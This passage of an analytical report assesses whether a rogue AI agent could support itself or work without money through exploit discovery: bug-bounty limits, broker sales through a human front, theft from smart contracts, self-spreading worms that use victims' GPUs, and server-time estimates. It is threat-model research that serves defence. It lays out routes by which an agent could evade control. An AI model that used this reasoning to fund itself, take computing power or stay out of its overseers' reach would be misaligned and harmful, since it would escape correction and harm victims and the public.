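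AI has also made rewards harder to collect, because it produces false reports as easily as true ones. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) describes how these reports overwhelmed the bounty platform Bugcrowd and the software projects curl and Nextcloud, and led some organisations to suspend their programmes. In October 2026 Google suspended its rewards for flaws in its own open-source software until 2027. According to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026), Google said that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated reports were invalid. The suspended programme had paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw. Google's other programmes remain open.

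9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* reports that in June 2026 Apple limited how many new reports a researcher can have open at once and added a 30-day cooling-off period. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple may also stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly send ineligible ones, and may permanently expel them after more than two such pauses. D'Antoine was right that AI reports were straining the programme, but he overstated Apple's response by describing the programme as paused, since it remained open.

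Limits like these matter more to an agent than to a human researcher, because an agent's main advantage is volume. Bynario, a start-up with seven employees, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's macOS in three weeks, according to MacRumors. Apple had blocked its submissions after five reports that year, and began reviewing its findings after the *Financial Times* took up the case. An anonymous agent would have more trouble getting a newspaper's help. The code-hosting service GitHub has introduced tiers that separate verified researchers from everyone else, which also favours people with an established identity.

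Good proof can make up for a researcher's lack of reputation. For some kinds of attack, Apple hides a marker called a Target Flag in its software, and capturing it shows that the exploit works. Apple pays awards for these reports as soon as it has verified them, before a fix is available. A researcher whose reports Apple has paused can still submit one that captures the right flag. An agent that builds dependable exploits could therefore compete better than one that only finds possible defects.

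An agent would still need a person to earn money from the flaws it finds, at least formally. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* allow the company to expel anyone who repeatedly submits false or ineligible reports, including AI-generated ones "not validated by human review". According to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, findings made with AI remain eligible when researchers test and verify them. Apple's security notes credit people who used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and in every case a person or company submitted the report.

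### Selling to a broker without a legal identity

Brokers pay more than most bounty programmes, and some ask little about the seller. Peter Williams sold stolen tools to Operation Zero under a false name, and the broker paid after testing them. An agent's working exploit might pass the same test, and current models could probably answer a buyer's technical questions in writing. But Operation Zero may have stopped buying since the American sanctions.

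Other buyers would be harder to satisfy. Crowdfense requires a confidentiality agreement, and an AI system can't be a party to a contract. American agencies buy mostly through contractors they already know. Identity checks could be another obstacle, since *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents could order computing from cloud providers but failed the providers' identity checks. The models it tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

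Payment in stages adds a risk. An agent shut down after the first payment would lose 40% of the price under Williams's $500,000 contract. An anonymous seller also cannot sue a broker that stops paying.

A flaw that the agent finds with a widely available model is probably a half-day, which others will soon find, so a broker will pay less than the advertised price for the exploit.

A human partner could overcome most of these obstacles by signing the agreement, passing the checks and receiving the money, perhaps without knowing that the seller was an AI system. This would also meet Apple's demand for human review. The fees of existing middlemen give some idea of what a partner would cost. From a $100,000 sale, the agent would receive $85,000 at the Grugq's 15% commission, but only $10,000 to $13,000 at the mark-up in the former White House official's example. Even $10,000 would cover the model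 fees for five of the n-day Windows exploits in Anthropic's study.

The partner can keep all the money, and the agent can't go to court, so its main protection is the promise of future business. A partner who expects ten more sales at a $15,000 commission stands to lose $150,000 by stealing $85,000 now. If the agent may not exist next month, the partner can't count on those commissions and does better by stealing. Using a partner also gives the authorities a person to question and a bank account to freeze.

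### Theft from smart contracts

An agent that steals money directly doesn't need a buyer for the flaws it finds. A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and moves the cryptocurrency it holds according to its code. A flaw in the code can let an outsider take the money. In November 2025 one attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the total value that smart contracts protect at more than $100 billion.

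In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured what AI agents could take from such contracts. They worked only with simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost any money. The study had three parts:

| Contracts tested | Contracts exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|
| 405 that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 | 207, by ten models together | $550.1 million |
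| 34 of these, exploited after the models' training data ended | 19, by three models together | Up to $4.6 million |
| 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw | 2, by each of two models | $3,694 |

The first two results show that the models have the skill, but they cannot show that using it would be profitable. Xiao, Killian and colleagues chose contracts that they already knew were vulnerable, whereas a thief would also have to search sound ones. Two of the 19 flaws accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, and the other 17 brought in about $22,000 each on average.

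The third test included the cost of searching. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each of the 2,849 contracts once for $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two new flaws worth an average of $1,847, which left a profit of $218 for the whole search, or $109 per exploit. In the break-even formula, p is 2 in 2,849 and p × B is $1.30, eight cents more than the cost of a run.

With only two successes, the search could easily have lost money. If searches of this size find two flaws on average, a repeat would have a 41% chance of finding one or none, and neither flaw alone would have covered the fees. The simulation also gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth about $1 billion at the time. A real agent without capital could use only exploits that need little money up front, unless it could borrow.

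Other people were after the same money. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000, and a well-meaning outsider rescued the funds exposed by the first. Timing also made a large difference. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues expect the search to become cheaper. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If GPT-5's fees also fell by 70% and revenue stayed the same, the profit would rise from $218 to about $2,650. But competing thieves would have the same cheaper models, and so would developers checking their contracts before publication.

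Models did better in later tests, but whether they could make a profit remains open. *CyberChainBench* (2026) again used contracts with known flaws, 200 cases in all. In simulation, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 took $44.7 million, so a thief would not need the most expensive model. Because the flaws were already known, these totals are weak evidence of what an agent would earn by searching unexamined contracts.

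Finding a flaw is still harder for agents than exploiting it. In EVMbench, a test built by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, the best agent exploited 72% of the flaws in one part of the test, but the best score for detecting flaws was 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. These scores may be a poor guide to how agents would perform on real contracts. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, object that the test ran most models only with their own maker's software and drew its flaws from auditing contests.

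### From takings to a living

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that support themselves, calls an agent self-funding when its expected revenue covers the sum of five costs: running the model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. GPT-5's search of the 2,849 contracts would have left $218 after model fees to cover the other four costs. The paper adds that money alone doesn't make an agent secure, because whoever controls the server or account it runs on can shut it down.

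The best-known early estimate of a rogue agent's income is based on email fraud, not software flaws. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered scams in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier by email to obtain a payment. METR calculated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of that market.

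That figure is at least 900,000 times the profit from GPT-5's search, but the two measure different things. METR multiplied the size of an existing criminal market by an assumed share, without testing whether agents could win that share from the people who run these scams now. METR's figure is also revenue, before subtracting costs. The smart-contract figure comes from an actual search, but the search was small and used 2025 models on contracts that mostly held little money.

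An agent may find it harder to receive money than to earn it. Banks have to verify the identity of the person or company that opens an account, so the proceeds of email fraud normally pass through accounts that people control. Software can hold a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank. An agent could therefore collect the proceeds of theft from smart contracts more easily than those of fraud, even though METR's estimate for fraud is much larger.

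An agent could also earn money openly. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with a large online following. An anonymous admirer then created a cryptocurrency linked to the chatbot and gave the chatbot a share, making it a millionaire on paper. The donors were paying for novelty, so later agents cannot count on similar gifts, but the $50,000 alone was more than 200 times what GPT-5's search would have earned.

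## Whether AI discovery frees a rogue agent from needing money

Human attackers buy exploits or pay people to write them. An AI system that writes its own might not need the money, so a rogue agent with no budget could attack targets that a human without money cannot. This argument has five premises:

1. Exploits are a main reason that human attackers need money.
2. An AI system can produce the exploits it needs for far less than the market price.
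3. A rogue agent would run on a model that is able to do this.
4. The agent could get the necessary computing power without paying for it.
5. It would not have to buy anything else.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold for the same agent and the same target, which is harder to show than any one of them. For example, a model small enough to run on the machines an agent can get may be too weak to find zero-days, and a flaw that gives access to a neglected server is no use against a phone.

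### What attackers spend their money on

The first premise looks weak for well-funded attackers. In 2013, the NSA's purchases of flaws equalled about 4% of its budget for breaking into foreign networks. A criminal group can spend all its money on wages before it buys anything. If the ten professionals in the crime syndicate RAND describes each work for six months at $100 an hour, their wages use up its $1 million budget.

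Many attackers don't need new exploits. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argued in September that old flaws still gave opportunistic criminals enough victims and that zero-day use had not yet increased. Google's count of zero-day use had already risen, though known flaws accounted for more of the growth in exploitation.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe raises a broader objection. He describes a criminal economy of access brokers, payment channels and markets for tools, and no single task limits most of it. Cheaper exploits alone would therefore change little.

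But Saxe also expects AI agents to transform this economy by helping with many tasks at once. An agent that does a hacker's work saves the hacker's wages as well as the price of the exploits. This suggests a better version of the premise, that attackers need money mainly for skilled labour, including the labour that goes into exploits. High wages would then support the argument.

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) conclude that the main obstacle to creating a highly damaging worm is developing what they call an "elite exploit". This kind of exploit spreads without any action by users, gives the attacker high privileges and works against widely used software. The experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed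 that developing one is much harder than the rest of the work, in many cases at least ten times harder.

Halstead and Righetti's main historical evidence is a leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the NSA had developed. Within about two months, other attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The leak shows that a free exploit can set off attacks that were not happening before. It is weaker evidence about whether attackers need money, because states have carried out the recent major worm attacks. A state could have paid for an exploit, so the leak helped by supplying scarce expertise.

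### Production cost and market price

An AI system can now make exploits for about $1,000 that resemble products brokers price far higher. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of GLM-5.3's working Firefox exploits at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The broker Crowdfense offers $300,000 for a full Firefox chain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Ament, Edelman and colleagues' description of one result, a website that could copy files from any visitor's computer. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, so keeping the browser up to date gave no protection. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

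However, no broker would pay $300,000 for such an exploit, because Mozilla already knew about the flaws and was about to ship the fixes. Crowdfense pays for exploits of flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. Finding an unknown flaw is a separate expense, and one flaw may not be enough. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that some of the flaws the model found are sandbox escapes, which are useful only when combined with another exploit.

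Heelan's experiments are another reason for caution. He had AI models write exploits for QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter with about a tenth as much code as those in Chrome and Firefox. The exploits used known gaps in the software's protections, and none defeated a protection in a generally new way.

Heelan adds that human exploit developers usually rely on the same gaps, so the models were working the way people normally do. In January 2026 he would not say for certain that they could do the same against a large browser engine until somebody had paid for the tokens to test it. By May, Mythos Preview had done so for about half of the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench.

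The market price also covers exclusivity, support and reliability, which a rogue agent may not want. An agent that wants to get into any one of a thousand similar servers can accept an exploit that fails three times in ten and will be public next month.

The second premise therefore holds for many single exploits when the agent can start from a published fix or description. It is less certain for zero-days. The earlier estimates of the cost of finding an exploitable flaw in OpenBSD ran from $6,600 to $177,000, and Crowdfense's $100,000 for a firewall exploit falls inside that range. Those estimates used results from early 2026. Newer models should do better, but nobody has published a comparable search with one.

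### Escaped models and downloaded ones

A frontier model, one of the most capable available, would satisfy the third premise if it became a rogue agent. GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days while OpenAI was testing it on known flaws. But a frontier model's developer keeps its parameters private, so a rogue model would have to obtain a copy of them or keep running on the developer's computers, where staff could switch it off.

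An agent built on an open-weight model has no such problem. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, a model developed by the Chinese company Z.ai, offers the model's parameters for download. Z.ai at first held them back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded since.

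But open-weight models are weaker. In October 2026, Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that they lag by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the underlying scores on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

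Other estimates from 2026 are mostly shorter:

| Estimate | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The first row comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also reports a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The second comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The last, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), does not measure hacking ability. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

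The cybersecurity estimates agree more closely than they seem to. The AI Security Institute and CAISI compared the release dates of models with similar abilities, while Epoch AI measured how far behind GLM-5.3 was in mid-October. GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind when it came out in August, and the gap then widened because no better open-weight model had replaced it. If this pattern continues, a model that can hack as well as GPT-6 Astra could in September 2026 should be available for download between January and April 2027.

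GLM-5.3 already does part of what the argument requires. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never past those of the Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity.

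Being half a year behind matters most in the search for zero-days. Defenders have been searching important software with Mythos Preview since April, so they have probably found many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 could find there. An agent using GLM-5.3 would have better chances with obscure programs and with systems whose owners don't install fixes. The lag matters much less for exploiting known flaws, because those stay unpatched for months.

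Commentators disagree about how much harm open-weight models will do. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that restricting access to the best closed models would soon make little difference. Lambert concluded in early October that the world would have coped even if Mythos Preview had been free to download in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After a run of critical flaws that people called "Black October", he largely stood by his view at the end of the month but wrote that he was nervous about it. The evidence on both sides concerns people using AI models, and a rogue agent would also have to keep itself running.

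### Twenty thousand dollars in server time

The fourth premise is that an agent could get its computing power without paying. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw during a test without buying anything, but OpenAI supplied the computing power (Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*). An agent without a developer to pay for its computing power would need to get a machine elsewhere.

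How much machine time it needs follows from the model fees in published tests. If F is the fees in dollars, p the price of one token, and R the number of tokens a server can read or write each second, then

server days = F ÷ (p × R × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

The search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. Claude Opus 4.6's Chrome exploit used 2.3 billion tokens and cost $2,283, or about $1 per million tokens. At that price, $20,000 buys about 20 billion tokens. A rogue agent might run a large open-weight model on a server with eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI models run on. If the server handles 10,000 tokens a second, the search would take about 23 days. At a rental price of $20 an hour, it would use about $11,100 worth of server time.

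The speed of the server is the least certain of these assumptions:

| Tokens handled per second | Time for 20 billion tokens | Rental value at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 93 days | $44,400 |
| 10,000 | 23 days | $11,100 |
| 40,000 | 6 days | $2,800 |

The number of tokens is also uncertain, because the OpenBSD search used Mythos Preview. If its tokens cost $5 per million, the search used 4 billion, and the middle estimate falls to less than five days. A weaker open-weight model might need several times as many tokens to find the same flaws, or miss them altogether. If it needed five times as many, the middle estimate would return to 23 days.

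On the middle assumptions, a Windows exploit that cost $2,000 in fees would take a server a little over two days to produce. That is a small amount of computing for a company that runs AI models, which may own thousands of GPUs, but a large amount to use on someone else's machine without permission. An owner who rents the server would see an extra $480 a day on the bill, and one who needs it for other work would notice that it had slowed down.

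Losing a machine would not necessarily ruin a search. Each of the thousand runs on OpenBSD would take about 33 minutes on this server, and an agent that lost access would lose the current run and any unsaved results. A two-day effort to build a single exploit would be harder to interrupt without losing work.

### A worm that ran on its victims' computers

A worm built for research in 2026 gives the most direct evidence that an AI system can take computing power instead of buying it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, as they report in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. In 15 week-long runs, it took full control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4.

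Most of the worm's individual attacks failed. Of 954 attempts on a machine, 346 gave it full control and 306, about one in three, ended with a new copy running. The worm succeeded because its copies kept attacking. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against machines with flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, because public information about each flaw gave it enough to work from.

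Guan and colleagues conclude that each additional machine costs the attacker nothing. The worm can run its model on GPUs in the machines it takes over, so their owners pay for the hardware and electricity. The attacker still has to pay for the first machine and for developing the worm, which took a team of researchers.

The evidence for the zero cost comes from two separate experiments. In the 15 main runs, the worm's model ran on a pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. In a smaller test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm set up both its model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Neither experiment ran the worm for a week entirely on machines it had taken over.

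The network was also much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one known flaw or weakness and could reach every other machine, and there was no antivirus software, active firewall or other monitoring. The network was designed with GPUs on five of its 33 machines. If each machine had independently had only a 10% chance of being vulnerable, there would have been a 59% chance that the worm could not break into any of those five and so gained no new computing power.

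Guan and colleagues disagree with Halstead and Righetti of GovAI less than their conclusions suggest. Guan and colleagues argue that AI-driven worms don't need new flaws, because real networks are full of known ones. Halstead and Righetti argue that the need for elite exploits limits worms that do billions of dollars of damage. An AI-driven worm may well spread through badly kept networks using known flaws but fail to get into most others. It is also slow. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of a small network with no defences, while WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

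A rogue agent could therefore gain a modest amount of computing power from known flaws and a great deal from an elite exploit. But it would need computing power to find such an exploit, so the second and fourth premises depend on each other. An agent that starts with nothing has to begin with machines that are easy to break into. A small model like the worm's can run on one GPU, but the larger models that find zero-days generally need several working together. Five scattered machines with one GPU each are therefore a poor substitute for the eight-GPU server in the example.

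Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters about a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months. Under GovAI's risk model, the expected damage from the first major worm would then rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round. They answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

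When GovAI made its assessment, no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, so it judged that AI had not reached that level. It could not rule out that a downloadable model of similar strength would reach it. GLM-5.3 now comes within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, but nobody has repeated GovAI's assessment for GLM-5.3.

### What an agent would still have to buy

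The fifth premise is false if it means that everything else is free. Building exploits is only one step in a campaign, as Anthropic notes, though historically it was the step most limited by scarce expertise. An attack may also require hosting for a website or for the agent itself, accounts with online services, and devices for testing the exploit.

Most of these things cost little, and an agent could sometimes steal them or use free services instead. However, an owner may notice a stolen account, and a provider may close a free one. Identity checks can be a bigger obstacle than the price, as they were for the agents in RepliBench.

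Test devices are the clearest exception. Testing an exploit for an open-source program takes only computing time, but testing a phone exploit requires physical phones. Somebody has to buy the phones, connect them and restart any that freeze during an attempt, and an agent with no money cannot hire anyone to do this.

It is easier to defend the weaker premise that nothing else the agent needs costs as much as the exploits and skilled labour it no longer has to buy. But even a small bill is a problem for an agent with no money. If hosting and accounts for an operation cost $300, the $218 left after model fees in GPT-5's simulated search of smart contracts would not cover them. A person who gave the agent a few hundred dollars, knowingly or not, would solve much of this problem.

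### A server, a company and a phone

How far the argument succeeds depends on the target.

| | Neglected server | Well-run company | Fully updated phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely way in | Known flaw | Zero-day, supplier or deceived employee | Chain of zero-days |
| Price of the exploit to a human attacker | Little or nothing | About $100,000 for a firewall | $5–7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain |
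| Strongest AI result | Small open-weight model took over such machines | Frontier model completed a full attack | AI found individual flaws |

Suppose a small hospital runs Parcel on a server that nobody has updated for a year. A rogue agent would need only a known flaw, and the small model in Guan and colleagues' worm could exploit many of those. All five premises are plausible for this target, but the first matters little because a human hacker with no money could also break in using a published exploit. The agent's advantage is mainly speed, since with enough computing power it can try thousands of servers while the human tries a few. Many of the servers it takes over will have no GPU, so they won't add to that computing power.

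A well-run company patches its internet-facing systems within days, trains its help desk and watches its network. An attacker may need a zero-day for the firewall and then weeks of careful work inside. Human attackers spend most on skilled labour during those weeks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading frontier model independently carried out every stage of an attack on a real network. That result does not show that the network was well defended, and Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, urges more spending on AI for attack and defence.

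The AI Security Institute's hardest practice network is a better guide, and only the two versions of GPT-6 Astra have solved it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, because it scores lower on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5.5, which is older than Sol. For now, the third premise therefore requires an escaped frontier model in this case. Such a model would need more hardware than the worm's small model and would have to run on it unnoticed for weeks.

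The company's defences create another difficulty, since the NCSC found AI agents easy to detect. An agent can try again after failing on a neglected server, but a failed attempt on this company may lead its staff to close the flaw and report it. The agent would then have to spend more server time searching for another flaw. It might avoid this search by getting in through a supplier instead.

Human attackers most clearly need money to get a zero-click chain for a fully updated phone, and the evidence that AI discovery could remove that need is weakest here. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that trials of the model found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android and widely used messaging apps. Researchers from two universities and several security companies took part, so the result does not show what the model could do alone. None of the flaws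 is a working phone exploit on its own, and no published test shows an AI system building a complete zero-click chain.

Suppose a chain needs five flaws, each as hard to find as a controlling flaw in OpenBSD. In the pessimistic estimate for OpenBSD, finding one such flaw takes an average of about 3.3 campaigns at $20,000 each. Finding five would cost roughly $333,000 in model fees, or take some 386 days on the eight-GPU server. The fees are only 5% to 7% of what Crowdfense offers for a finished chain, but they do not cover building the exploits, fitting them together and testing them on real phones.

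A year would also be too long if defenders are searching the same software. If secret flaws now last six months on average, the first flaw the agent found would have only a one-in-seven chance of still being secret when the search ended. With 13 such servers, the agent could finish in a month, but it would have to keep all 13 or replace any it lost.
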